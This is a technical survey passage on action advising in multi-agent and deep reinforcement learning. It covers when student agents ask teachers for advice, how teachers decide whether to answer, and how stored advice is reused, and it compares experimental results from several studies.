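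where n(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s and v_a is a scaling constant. In a state it has never visited, the agent always asks. With v_a at 0.5, the value da Silva and colleagues used, the probability is 67 percent after one visit and under 2 percent after 100. Adding up these probabilities over any number of visits gives a total of about a dozen requests per state, so an agent gradually stops asking even if its budget never runs out.

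A teammate with some giving budget left answers with probability

P_give(s) = 1 − (1 + v_g)^(−C(s))

where C(s) is the teammate's confidence in the student's state. There are two versions of C(s), both based on the teammate's own visits:

- visit-count version: C(s) = log₂ n(s)
- Q-value version: C(s) = √n(s) × [max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)]

The visit-count version works with any learning algorithm. The Q-value version includes the state importance formula, which alone is misleading when the teacher is a beginner. With a learning rate of 0.1, one lucky goal can raise the Q-value of a shot from 0 to 0.1 while the untried actions stay at 0. The gap between Q-values then reflects only which action the agent happened to try first. Multiplying the gap by √n(s) reduces this effect. With v_g at 1.5, an agent with a gap of 0.1 answers 9 percent of the time after one visit and 60 percent of the time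 after 100.

### One exchange in numbers

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, play on the same team. Agent A enters a state it has visited four times, so it asks for advice with probability 1.5^(−2), or 44 percent. The table shows how likely its teammates are to answer, using the experiment's v_g values of 0.5 for the visit-count version and 1.5 for the Q-value version.

| Teammate | Visits | Gap between Q-values | Answers (visit-count version) | Answers (Q-value version) |
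|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 16 | 0.30 | 80% | 67% |
| C | 100 | 0.02 | 93% | 17% |

C has visited the state more often than B, but its Q-values for the actions are almost equal. It will probably answer in the visit-count version, but will probably stay silent in the Q-value version and leave the answer to B.

If only B answers, A follows B's suggestion, and A's asking budget and B's giving budget each fall by one. If both answer, A's asking budget and both giving budgets each fall by one. If neither answers, no budget changes and A chooses its move as usual.

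When several teammates answer, the student takes a majority vote that excludes its own preference. In a team of three, the student gets at most two answers, so the vote is either unanimous or tied. A majority can outvote a mistaken teammate only in a team of at least four.

### Three attackers and a goalkeeper

The experiment used Half Field Offense, a simplified form of the RoboCup soccer simulation. Three learning attackers tried to score against a goalkeeper that followed the strategy of Helios, which won RoboCup's 2D simulation league in 2012. An attacker with the ball could shoot, dribble, or pass to its nearer or farther teammate. All three received 1 point for a goal and lost 1 point if the goalkeeper caught the ball or the ball left the field.

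Each attacker could receive advice 1,000 times and give it 1,000 times, enough to guide every step of about ten successful episodes. Da Silva and colleagues trained each team for 5,000 episodes, tested it every 20 episodes without advice, and repeated the procedure 50 times.

They compared their method with learning alone and with two older methods, importance advising and episode sharing. For importance advising, they made each attacker the fixed teacher of another. In episode sharing, agents send each other full records of successful episodes, and each recorded step uses one unit of budget. The table shows when the percentage of episodes ending in a goal differed significantly from that of a team without advice.

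| Method | Compared with no advice | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value version | better from episode 1,400 to the end | less than 40% used |
| Visit-count version | better from 1,400 to 1,900 and after 4,000 | some left at the end |
| Importance advising | worse from about 100 to 750, then no different | gone by about 750 |
| Episode sharing | better from 600 to 800, then no different | gone after 80 episodes |

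Each run included 250 tests, so about a dozen could come out significant at the 95 percent level by chance. The brief advantage of episode sharing is therefore weak evidence. The advantage of the Q-value version lasted 3,600 episodes and is much more convincing.

Teams using either version also performed better at the end of training than teams without advice. Zhan and Taylor's proof that a limited amount of advice can't change final performance doesn't rule this out, because it covers one student in a fixed task, whereas here each attacker's learning changes the task for the other two. The teams may also have needed more than 5,000 episodes to finish learning.

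In a second test, da Silva and colleagues added mistake correcting to both versions and to importance advising. The two versions performed as well as before with less advice. Importance advising did worse than it had without mistake correcting, and the difference was significant after episode 2,700. Its budget lasted longer, but the teachers used it to give more misleading advice.

Adding one pre-trained attacker improved every team, including the one without advice. The Q-value version was still significantly better than learning alone after about 1,300 episodes, but importance advising was worse for several hundred early episodes. The two beginners were still giving bad advice alongside the expert's good advice.

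Omidshafiei and colleagues later tried the method in their two-agent games and found no clear benefit. In the corridor, pairs reached a final value of 0.57 with the visit-count version, 0.49 with the Q-value version and 0.56 without advice. On the larger grid, the corresponding values were 0.43, 0.39 and 0.42. Soccer attackers can share experience more easily because they face similar choices whenever they have the ball, whereas partners in these games need to go opposite ways.

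### When agents cannot count states

Visit counts work only if the agent returns to the same states. An agent that uses a neural network may meet millions of slightly different states, so nearly every count would be zero or one. In *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana replaced visit counts with random network distillation, a technique originally designed to encourage exploration.

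Each agent has two extra neural networks. One, G, keeps its random starting weights permanently. The other, Ĝ, learns to reproduce G's output on the states the agent trains on. The agent's uncertainty in a state is the remaining error:

u(s) = ‖Ĝ(s) − G(s)‖²

The error is small for states like those the agent has trained on often and large for unfamiliar ones. An agent asks for advice if its error is above 10 and can answer requests if its error is below 3. In between, it does neither. A teacher whose error is low enough either answers every request, as in early advising, or answers only when the state is also important.

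Ilhan and colleagues tested this on a 10-by-10 grid where three agents had to cover three landmarks as quickly as possible. They reasoned that agents can help each other only if their knowledge differs, so they formed two teams whose members had different training. One team had a beginner, an agent with 10,000 episodes of training and an agent with 20,000. In the other team, each agent had trained for 10,000 episodes with a different arrangement of starting positions. The experiment therefore didn't test agents that all start untrained.

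They tried both rules with six budgets, from 1,000 suggestions to an unlimited number, and ran each combination ten times. The table gives the result for each rule's best budget.

| Team | Advice | Area under the learning curve | Final score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different amounts of training | none | 68.3 | 0.87 |
| | early advising | 68.9 | 0.88 |
| | importance advising | 69.6 | 0.88 |
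| Different starting positions | none | 105.5 | 0.86 |
| | early advising | 112.7 | 0.89 |
| | importance advising | 107.6 | 0.87 |

Advice made almost no difference to the team whose members had different amounts of training. Only one of the 96 comparisons with the unadvised team was significant, fewer than expected by chance. Early advising helped the other team more, increasing the area by 7 percent and significantly improving the final score.

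The first team gained surprisingly little, since one member had come from a team that scored 0.91. Ilhan and colleagues point out that an agent's experience depends on the teammates it trained with. An agent that learned to leave the nearest landmark to a capable partner may give poor advice to a beginner. They also suspect that replay memory, which stores past experiences for repeated training, delays the effect of advice.

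Early advising gave the second team identical results with budgets of 10,000, 20,000 and unlimited suggestions. The agents stopped asking once they were familiar enough with the game, so the uncertainty threshold limited the advice before the budget did.

### Teachers rewarded for a partner's learning

The agents in these experiments decide when to advise, but always recommend the action they would take themselves. Omidshafiei and colleagues trained agents to choose the advice as well. Each agent learns a student policy for when to ask and a teacher policy for which of the partner's actions to recommend, if any. The teacher policy takes as input the partner's observation and Q-values, and the teacher's own Q-values for the partner's situation. A teacher can therefore tell its partner to go left even if the teacher would have gone right.

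Training alternates between two phases. The agents first learn the game from scratch using their current advising policies, then update those policies according to how much the advice helped.

It is difficult to measure how much advice helps a student learn. If the teacher receives the game's reward, it learns to recommend the best action every time. In the repeated two-action game, the pair then scored well while the advice continued but played badly without it. The student had not learned to choose good actions on its own, partly because the teacher never suggested exploratory moves.

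Omidshafiei and colleagues compared six teacher rewards based on the student's learning. The most successful gives the teacher 1 if the student's highest Q-value is above a threshold after the student learns from the advised step, and 0 otherwise. The threshold can be a fraction of the value a student reaches without teaching. The table compares this reward with two of the others, using the average final value in each game.

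| Teacher's reward | Two-action game | Corridor | Larger grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teaching | 2.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Improvement in the pair's performance | 4.16 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Teacher's estimate of the mistake avoided, as in Q-Teaching | 4.52 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Student's Q-value above a threshold | 4.52 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

Improvement in performance, which seems the most natural measure, was noisy and required playing out whole games after each piece of advice. In the corridor, all five unsuccessful rewards led to lower averages than no teaching. Omidshafiei and colleagues chose the best reward by its results in these same games, so its advantage may be smaller elsewhere. That reward could also be misleading in principle, since a student can have high Q-values because it overestimates its prospects.

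The method has no advice budget, but it can subtract a penalty from the teacher's reward for each suggestion. Without a penalty, both agents in the corridor learned to advise each other to go in opposite directions. With a penalty of 0.5, one agent gave nearly all the advice.

### Measuring the effect on a neural network

The method also depends on the student learning from each step immediately, so that any change follows directly from the latest advice. A student with a neural network usually learns from a random batch of stored experiences, some of which come from much earlier advice. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Hierarchical Teaching Policies for Cooperative Agents*, addressed this by testing the advice on a copy of the student:

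1. The agents advise each other for a whole episode and record what happens.
2. The method copies both agents' current policies and trains the copies only on that episode.
3. The copies practise without advice, and the total reward they earn becomes the teachers' reward.
4. The real agents then learn from their stored experiences, including the advised episode and the practice.

In step 2, the copies learn only from the new episode, so older advice can't affect the comparison between advised episodes. The teachers also recommend short-term goals, such as a position to reach, and each agent uses a separate policy to choose the movements that get it there.

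Kim and colleagues tested the method with pairs of agents that had to work together to push boxes. In the harder task, one agent already knew how to move a light box to the left, and the other knew how to move a heavy box to the right. Each had to teach the other its half of the task.

| Method in the two-box task | Area under the learning curve |
|---|---|
| No teaching, no short-term goals | 1,833 |
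| No teaching, with short-term goals | 4,288 |
| Omidshafiei and colleagues' method, with short-term goals | 2,820 |
| Hand-written rule from Amir and colleagues, with short-term goals | 4,691 |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 5,032 |

Most of the improvement came from using short-term goals. Teaching added 17 percent to that, while the hand-written rule, which requires no learned teaching policy, added 9 percent. The older learned method did worse than no teaching, as Kim and colleagues expected for students that learn from stored batches. They included the copies' practice in their count of training episodes, but the learning curve covers only one group of students and omits the earlier groups on which the teachers learned.

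### Sharing experience through a temporary source

Castagna's 2025 thesis, *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, and a 2023 paper of the same name by Castagna and Dusparic replace action advice with records of experience. Every few hundred episodes, the method chooses one of the learning agents as a temporary source, either the one with the lowest average uncertainty or the one with the best recent results. Its teammates then select a fixed number of its stored steps and train on them. Each step contains the state, action, reward and next state, along with the source's uncertainty when it recorded the step.

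In the most effective version, each agent selects the steps where its own uncertainty exceeds the source's by the most. For example, an agent would choose a step where its error was 8 and the source's was 1 over a step where its error was 9 and the source's was 7. Two agents can therefore receive different steps from the same source.

Castagna and Dusparic also changed how agents measure uncertainty. With random network distillation on states alone, an agent may become confident close to a goal it has never reached. They instead fed the networks the state, action, reward and next state. In one test, the agent repeated an action 250 times in the same state, then switched to another action. After the switch, the uncertainty based on states alone stayed flat, while theirs rose sharply.

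The results varied by task. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, sharing sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and all methods performed about equally. Differences were also small in a game where teams of predators chase prey. In a soccer game with three learning attackers against two defenders, sharing doubled the team's chance of scoring over the last 5,000 of 20,000 episodes, compared with learning alone. This took little sharing. Each transfer gave 100 steps to every attacker except the source, and no attacker received more than about 4,500 steps in total.

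A third soccer team could ask trained experts for advice when its attackers were unsure. It did much better early in training, but levelled off after about 7,000 episodes, and by the end its lead had almost disappeared. Temporary advisers can therefore replace an expert given enough training time, but an expert is far more useful to a team that needs results soon.

Castagna and Dusparic left action advice between learners out of the soccer experiment because asking every attacker for its uncertainty at every step was impractical, so the experiment doesn't show whether sharing experience works better. Sharing experience avoids that communication, but their agents all had the same observations, actions and rewards. The thesis adds a ride-sharing simulation and reports that the benefit of sharing generally grows with the difficulty of the task.

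### Shared mistakes and confident errors

Advice from a teammate doesn't help if the teammate would make the same mistake. In da Silva and colleagues' study, attackers began by taking long shots as soon as they got the ball, and rarely scored. Suppose one of these attackers asks for advice and two teammates with the same habit tell it to shoot. It would probably have shot anyway, so the advice uses up budget without improving the move. The advice also removes the 10 percent chance that the attacker would have made a random move and perhaps discovered a useful pass.

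Agreement between teammates is also less informative when they share mistakes. Suppose two teammates choose between two actions and each is right 60 percent of the time. When they agree, they are right 69 percent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 60 percent if they always make the same mistakes. None of these experiments measured how much the agents' mistakes overlapped. The clearest gains came where their knowledge differed by design, as in the box-pushing task and the team trained from different starting positions.

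A confident but mistaken teammate is a harder problem because visit counts and random network distillation measure how familiar an agent is with a situation, not how well it acts there. An attacker that has taken the same bad shot 1,000 times will readily advise others to shoot. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the number of visits is a very coarse guide to the quality of a policy. Castagna and Dusparic measure uncertainty over whole steps, which shows whether an agent has tried an action, but repeating a bad action still lowers the agent's uncertainty.

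Choosing the source of advice by recent results comes closer to measuring competence. However, an agent with a high overall score can still be wrong in a particular state, and when all teammates receive the same reward, their scores can't show which of them is playing badly. Da Silva and colleagues concluded in their 2020 survey that it was an open problem how an agent should choose a new teacher and judge its trustworthiness. In the 2017 method, the student is protected from bad advice mainly because it learns from the outcome of the advised action and asks less often as it gains experience.

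A more direct check is whether the student performs better after learning from the advice. Omidshafiei and colleagues suggest that agents in larger teams could score each teacher based partly on its past teaching, but they didn't test this. Kim and colleagues already check something similar by training copies on the advised episode and letting them practise alone. Harmful advice should lower the copies' scores, however confident the teacher was. This requires extra practice after every advised episode, and they have tried it only with two agents. In a larger team, the copies' scores would reflect everyone's advice, so the method would also need to work out which teacher was wrong.

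## Deep learning students that ask when unsure or in a new state

A student that learns with a neural network rarely meets the same state twice, so it cannot judge what it knows by counting visits. Its Q-values don't reliably show what it knows either. In Pong, the Atari version of table tennis, the network gives a Q-value for every action on any screen, including screens unlike any it has trained on. If it gives 8 for "up" and 2 for "down", that large gap could come from a thousand earlier rallies or from the network's random starting weights. Under Clouse's rule, the student asks when the gap is small, so it would not ask in either case.

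Researchers have given deep learning students a separate signal for deciding when to ask for advice. An uncertainty signal measures how unsure the student's model is about the value of its actions, and a novelty signal measures how much the current state differs from earlier ones.

### Several estimates of the same Q-value

Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave the student's network five output layers, or heads, instead of one. Each head estimates every Q-value separately. The heads start from different random weights, and each can train on its own random selection of the stored experiences, but they share the rest of the network. Where the student has plenty of experience, the heads' estimates move towards the same value. Where it has little, they stay scattered. The student's uncertainty in a state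 is the variance across the h heads, averaged over the actions:

μ(s) = (1/|A|) Σ var( Q₁(s, a), …, Q_h(s, a) )

Before each move, the student computes μ(s). If μ(s) is above a threshold and some of the advice budget remains, the student asks the teacher and takes the advised action. Otherwise it acts on the average of the heads' Q-values.

The table gives invented estimates for two states, each with two possible moves:

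| | State A: left | State A: right | State B: left | State B: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Head 2 | 0.52 | 0.62 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Head 3 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Head 4 | 0.51 | 0.61 | −0.7 | 0.4 |
| Head 5 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Variance | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

The heads agree in state A, where μ is 0.0002, and disagree in state B, where μ is 0.20. With a threshold of 0.11, the student asks only in B. The average Q-values of the two moves differ by 0.1 in both states, so Clouse's rule would treat the two states alike.

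More heads give a steadier estimate of uncertainty but add parameters to train. With only two heads, the student's uncertainty sometimes jumped when it met new situations.

### A grid with holes, and Pong

The simpler of the two test tasks was a grid in which the student earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 1 for falling into a hole. On any square next to a hole, it had a 25 percent chance of falling in, whatever it did. The teacher followed the best possible policy and could advise on up to 700 steps during 1,000 episodes. Da Silva and colleagues compared four students over 200 repetitions: one without advice, one that received advice at random moments, one whose teacher used importance advising, and one that asked when its uncertainty exceeded 0.11.

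The student that asked when uncertain did better than the random one and the one without advice. It did as well as the student with importance advising but used less advice, because it stopped asking once its heads agreed. The other two advised students used up the budget, and importance advising also needed more of the teacher's attention.

In Pong, the teacher was an agent trained until it could win a game 21–0. The students trained for 3 million steps with a threshold of 0.1, and the experiment was repeated 20 times. The student that asked when unsure clearly outscored all the others, including the one with importance advising, and again used less advice. Its lead over learning alone appeared only after about a million steps, because a Pong player must learn a sequence of moves before its score improves.

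These results are encouraging but leave two doubts. The shaded bands around the Pong curves are 60 percent confidence intervals, and the usual 95 percent intervals would be more than twice as wide. Also, in the grid, once the student's uncertainty passed the threshold, the teacher kept advising until the end of the episode. Da Silva and colleagues describe this extended help only for the uncertainty rule. If the other students received isolated suggestions, some of the uncertainty-based student's advantage may have come from following the teacher for longer.

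### Uncertainty that more data cannot remove

The disagreement between heads estimates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of experience and shrinks as the student gathers more. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the task, so more experience cannot remove it.

Suppose that from a certain square of the grid, the student has a 75 percent chance of ending up at the goal, for 1 point, and otherwise ends up in a hole, for −1. After thousands of visits, its heads all estimate the square's average value at about 0.5, so its epistemic uncertainty is close to zero, but the outcomes still have a variance of 0.75. A student that asked wherever outcomes varied widely would ask on every visit, long after it had learned the best move, even though the teacher could not predict the next chance outcome.

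A student that asks only when its heads disagree avoids this waste but can still ask for advice it doesn't need. Amir and colleagues had already found that uncertain states are often unimportant. The heads may also disagree about the moves' values but agree on which move is best. If three heads value left at −0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, and right at 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively, the variance is about 0.17 for each move, enough to trigger a request, even though every head prefers right. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* makes this objection to uncertainty signals in general, and adds that a familiar state can still need advice if a small change in the estimates would change which move the student prefers.

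A student that asks based on novelty wastes advice on states that look new but call for a familiar move. In Pong, a new score at the top of the screen could make a state look new. All these signals can also fail to prompt a request for advice when the student has settled on a wrong action.

### When the teacher arrives late

That failure is most likely if the student trains alone at first. Suppose a student has spent 25,000 steps in a maze without finding the exit, the only source of reward. Because it has never received a reward, its Q-values have settled near zero and its uncertainty is low. If a teacher now becomes available, the student doesn't ask for advice, because it isn't uncertain and the nearby squares are no longer new after hundreds of visits.

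Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana proposed a remedy in *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty*. It uses random network distillation, the technique from their earlier work on teams, in which one network learns to reproduce another's output and the remaining error measures novelty. The new version trains the learning network only on states in which the student has received advice, instead of on every state from which the student learns:

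1. The student computes the error n(s) between the two networks for its present state.
2. It asks with probability n(s)/η, where η is a threshold. If n(s) is η or more, it always asks.
3. If it asks, it follows the advice, and the learning network takes one training step on that state alone.
4. If it doesn't ask, the learning network stays as it was.

With η at 0.001, the student always asks for advice in a state with an error of 0.002. Once advice has brought the error down to 0.0004, the student asks there 40 percent of the time. The error measures how new the advice would be, regardless of how often the student has visited the state. When the teacher arrives late, the error is still high everywhere, so the student starts asking.

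Training on one state at a time also makes the network partly forget older ones, so their errors rise again and the student occasionally asks for advice on them again. Ilhan and his co-authors regard this as useful, because carrying out an expert's move once does not guarantee that the student has learned it. The update also takes effect immediately, whereas an uncertainty signal reacts more slowly if the student learns from a store of past experiences. It may take some time for the student to train on a newly advised state enough to change its estimates, and it may ask about that state again in the meantime.

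They tested the idea in a 9-by-9 grid with pits, where the student had 50 steps to reach the goal and one move in ten was random. Training lasted 100,000 steps, and the budget was 5,000 or 50,000 suggestions. They compared the same six students as in the table of game scores below. When the teacher was present from the start and the budget was small, every method worked reasonably well except random asking, which was no better than no advice. Reaching the goal took a long run of correct moves, which a student that followed the teacher only half the time seldom completed.

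When the teacher arrived at step 25,000, the students relying on uncertainty and on ordinary state novelty failed to learn from it, while the student relying on advice novelty succeeded with both budgets. This is strong evidence that advice novelty helps when the teacher arrives late, which is the situation it was designed for. Its weakness is that it ignores the student's own progress, so a student that had mastered the task before the teacher came would ask just as often as one that had learned nothing.

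### Scores in five small Atari games

The same study used MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. The teacher was present throughout training, which lasted 1.5 million steps. The table gives final scores with a budget of 50,000 suggestions, along with each teacher's score.

| Student asks | Asterix | Breakout | Freeway | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 11.3 | 54.1 | 6.7 | 5.1 | 124.5 |
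| From the start (early advising) | 23.7 | 59.8 | 9.2 | 32.3 | 127.5 |
| At random | 16.0 | 86.8 | 9.2 | 37.3 | 126.7 |
| When uncertain | 21.7 | 86.7 | 9.5 | 34.7 | 129.2 |
| In new states | 24.3 | 92.1 | 9.8 | 39.3 | 127.7 |
| Where advice would be new | 24.3 | 97.2 | 9.5 | 43.2 | 126.1 |
| *Teacher's score* | *29.3* | *81.2* | *5.8* | *146.6* | *146.1* |

In three of the five games (Asterix, Freeway and Space Invaders), early advising's final scores did not differ significantly from those of the student using advice novelty. Early advising did significantly worse in Breakout and Seaquest, and those two games account for nearly all of advice novelty's average lead of 20 percent.

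The games seem to need different advising schedules. In Asterix, as in the grid, the student probably benefits from following the teacher for many steps in a row, which would explain why early advising did well and random asking did badly. In Breakout, a student that has hit the ball has little to do until the ball comes back, so most of the advice in a long run is to wait.

Advice novelty was never significantly better than ordinary state novelty in these final scores. With a budget of 250,000, it was significantly better only in Breakout. Its clearest advantage is therefore with the late teacher. The larger budget also changed the order of the methods. On average, the uncertain student's learning speed was 40 percent higher than that of early advising, compared with 37 percent for random asking, 31 percent for advice novelty and 27 percent for state novelty. Random asking was significantly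 faster than advice novelty in three games.

### The threshold again

The three methods with a signal also had an advantage over early and random advising because only they had a threshold to tune. Ilhan and his co-authors chose a separate threshold for each game, using the smaller budget, and the best value for advice novelty ranged from 0.001 in Asterix to 0.05 in Freeway and Seaquest.

A suitable threshold is hard to guess because the size of the signal depends on the task and changes as the student learns. If a designer multiplied every reward by ten, the Q-values would grow tenfold and their variance a hundredfold, so with a threshold of 0.11 the student would ask for advice in almost every state. İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2021), in *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation*, object that tuning the threshold is unrealistic because it requires trial runs on the task the student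 is about to learn.

Their alternative uses a separate network that learns to predict the teacher's advice. After each round of training, the student measures that network's uncertainty in every advised state where its prediction is correct, and sets the new threshold at a fixed percentile of those values. If the percentile were 90, the student would ask for advice wherever the network was more uncertain than in 90% of those states. As with advice novelty, this uncertainty depends only on the advice received so far.

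*Uncertainty Methods in Active Reinforcement Learning* (Nuttall, 2022), a master's thesis supervised by Taylor, instead compares the student's current uncertainty with its recent values. The student asks for advice when its current uncertainty is higher than a certain share of those values, initially 75 percent. The share rises by 5 percentage points after an episode that goes at least as well as the recent average and falls by 5 after one that goes worse, so an improving student asks less. The rule does not depend on the scale of the uncertainty signal, but someone still has to choose the starting share and the step size. The results were similar to those with tuned thresholds in three of four tasks. In the fourth, landing a spacecraft, one method's gain roughly halved, another's more than doubled, and a third method did worse than learning alone, though the margins of error were wide.

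### Comparisons between signals

Nuttall mainly wanted to compare three ways of measuring uncertainty. An ensemble of separate networks works much like the heads. Dropout switches off random parts of one network and measures how much its output changes. A variance network learns to predict the spread of its own training targets, so it measures aleatoric uncertainty. Each student could ask for advice up to 2,000 times. The table shows how much each method added to the area under the learning curve compared with learning alone, averaged over 15 runs.

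| Task | Ensemble | Dropout | Variance network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (balancing a pole) | +88 | +46 | +297 |
| Acrobot | +2,319 | +1,217 | +4,022 |
| Mountain Car | +894 | +206 | +806 |
| Lunar Lander | +857 | +723 | +832 |

The variance network did significantly better than the ensemble in Cartpole and Acrobot, and about as well in the other two. This is surprising, since asking for advice because of irreducible randomness should waste it. Cartpole and Acrobot involve almost no randomness, so the training targets vary mainly because the student's own estimates keep changing. The variance the network predicts may therefore reflect how much the student still has to learn, which could explain the result. The variance network also learns by a different formula, which could have improved its performance even without advice.

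The students also made their requests at very different times. By episode 30 of Cartpole, the student with dropout had used all 2,000 requests, the student with the variance network had used 262, and the student with the ensemble had used an average of one. Nuttall tried 24 combinations of settings for each method in each task and reported the best. The comparison shows that the choice of measure matters, but because it included no student that asked at random, it does not show how much any measure adds beyond spreading the requests well over time.

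Nuttall also checked whether the uncertainty estimates were accurate. A 90 percent interval around a Q-value should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. None of the three methods met this standard, and most of the errors were toward overconfidence. In Lunar Lander, the ensemble's estimates were much more accurate than the variance network's, but with a fixed threshold the student using the ensemble learned no faster. To decide when to ask, a student may only need to rank its states by uncertainty.

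Other methods decide when to ask using a signal from outside the student's main network. In *Agent-Aware Training for Agent-Agnostic Action Advising in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue that a signal taken from the student is affected by the student's errors, while one that ignores the student adapts poorly to it. They use a separate model to measure how similar states are, and report faster learning than with either kind of signal. In *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sahir and Das (2022) measure uncertainty with a secondary network, and in one version the student asks only if its model of the teacher is also uncertain. They conclude that this may improve learning in several Atari games.

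Two experiments from 2026 give little reason to prefer one signal over another. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car to cross junctions without traffic lights. The car asked for advice when either its epistemic or its aleatoric uncertainty was high compared with recent values. It then followed the expert for a set number of steps and had to drive alone for the same number before asking again. The expert could advise for up to half of the training steps. Abouelazm and colleagues tried two epistemic measures, one comparing the heads' predictions for all outcomes and one comparing only their predictions for the worst outcomes. The table shows the percentage of successful crossings at two traffic densities.

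| Steps advised per request | Worst outcomes, 75% density | Worst outcomes, full density | All outcomes, 75% density | All outcomes, full density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.3 | 52.7 | 64.3 | 47.6 |
| 5 | 73.5 | 60.7 | 72.6 | 57.8 |
| 10 | 69.6 | 59.3 | 67.9 | 60.6 |

Without advice, the car succeeded in 67.0 and 55.3 percent of crossings. Asking for five steps of advice at a time improved on this with both uncertainty measures, but asking for one step at a time did not with either. Abouelazm and colleagues prefer the worst-outcome measure, but the best results for the two measures are within a percentage point of each other, and they trained each version only three times. How long the car followed the expert mattered more than which uncertainty measure it used. They did not test epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately or include a car that asked at random.

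*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* has the controls that most of this work lacks. Its student could ask a small language model for moves in two BabyAI tasks. With the smaller of two advisors, a student that asked when uncertain made over 550 calls but scored 0.087 in one task and 0.111 in the other, slightly below the 0.093 and 0.124 of a student that never asked. Bad advice was part of the reason, since asking at every step lowered the scores much further.

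The paper's own rule has the student estimate how much an answer would improve its results and ask only if the gain exceeds the price of the call. In the first task, this student scored 0.122 with 75 calls. In a further test, the researchers gave other students the same number of calls, made either at random or at the start of training. The rule beat random asking in one of four comparisons and was never distinguishable from asking at the start. Its benefit came from making few calls to an unreliable advisor.

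## Storing and imitating past advice

Most of the students described so far follow each piece of advice once and don't store it. When such a student returns to the same state, it may do something else or use more of its budget asking for the same advice. Several groups have therefore had students store advice and repeat it, which takes none of the teacher's time.

### Why a student may lose good advice

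*Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2020) compares the student to a soccer rookie whose coach tells him to shoot from a certain spot. If the shot misses, the rookie will probably try something else from that spot until the coach repeats the advice.

Suppose the rookie's Q-value is 0.2 for "shoot" and 0.5 for "dribble". A goal earns 1 point and a miss loses 1. Shots from this spot go in 8 times out of 10, so shooting is really worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the coach is right. With a learning rate of 0.1, one advised shot changes the Q-value for "shoot" as follows:

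- after a goal: 0.2 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.28
- after a miss: 0.2 + 0.1 × (−1 − 0.2) = 0.08

In both cases "dribble" still has the higher Q-value, so the student will dribble next time. After a miss, the student also values "shoot", the correct action, less than it did. On average, "shoot" overtakes "dribble" only at the fourteenth shot. If the student has four actions and explores on 10 percent of its moves, it shoots at random about once in 40 visits, so the other thirteen shots would take over 500 visits. With a learning rate of 0.001, which Zhu and colleagues used in one of their games, the student would need nearly 1,400 shots.

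A deep learning student gets more out of each piece of advice because it stores the advised step and trains on it repeatedly. But if a good action happens to fail, the student trains repeatedly on that failure, and only trying the action more times can show that the advice was good.

### Three rules for repeating advice

The student in Zhu and colleagues' method keeps a table of the states in which it has received advice and the action recommended in each. It asks for advice by the method da Silva and colleagues proposed in 2017, in which a student asks less often the more it has visited a state. When it returns to an advised state, one of three rules determines whether it repeats the stored action:

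- **Repeat while the Q-value rises.** After each use, the student checks how much the update changed the action's Q-value. If the value rose by more than a set threshold, the student keeps the advice. Otherwise it deletes it.
- **Repeat a fixed number of times.** The student repeats the action on its next L visits, then stops.
- **Repeat with a falling probability.** The student repeats the action with probability ρ^m, where m is the number of times it has already followed the advice. With ρ at 0.8, the probability drops to about half after three uses. With ρ at 0.99, that takes 69 uses.

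A student that doesn't repeat the advised action can ask again or choose for itself, and any new suggestion replaces the old one. Repeating advice uses no budget, but under all three rules the student stops repeating it once its asking budget runs out. In the soccer example, the coach's correct advice leads to a miss one time in five, and the first rule would delete the advice after a miss.

Zhu and colleagues tested the rules in three games. In a version of Mario with randomly generated levels, a single student learned from a trained teacher. In Predator-Prey, four beginners had to surround a fleeing fifth agent. The third game was Half Field Offense, the soccer simulation from the 2017 study, again with three beginners as attackers. The budgets were 50,000 suggestions in Mario, 4,000 in Predator-Prey and 600 in Half Field Offense. The table shows averages over all of training, with each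 rule at the best of three settings.

| Student | Mario: reward per episode | Predator-Prey: steps to catch the prey (fewer is better) | Half Field Offense: episodes with a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 1,286 | 388 | 59.9% |
| Advice followed once | 1,239 | 371 | 61.9% |
| Repeated while the Q-value rises | 1,362 | 449 | 62.3% |
| Repeated a fixed number of times | 1,538 | 325 | 63.6% |
| Repeated with falling probability | 1,520 | 313 | 64.0% |

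In Mario, following each piece of advice only once helped the student for about 12,000 episodes, but it then fell behind a student that had never had a teacher. Zhu and colleagues think the student had probably not mastered the advised actions because the game is so random. Repeating the advice turned this loss into a gain of about 20 percent. In all three games, the fixed-number and falling-probability rules also used less of the advice budget than following advice once.

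The rule based on rising Q-values was the weakest of the three in every game, and in Predator-Prey it did worse than no advice. The other two rules need careful tuning. A ρ of 0.99 worked best in Predator-Prey, but in Half Field Offense it lowered the average to 56.2 percent, below that of attackers without advice. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the attackers having too few chances to explore and following poor advice for too long. But the predators, like the attackers, were beginners advising one another, so a designer could hardly have predicted which game needed the slower decay.

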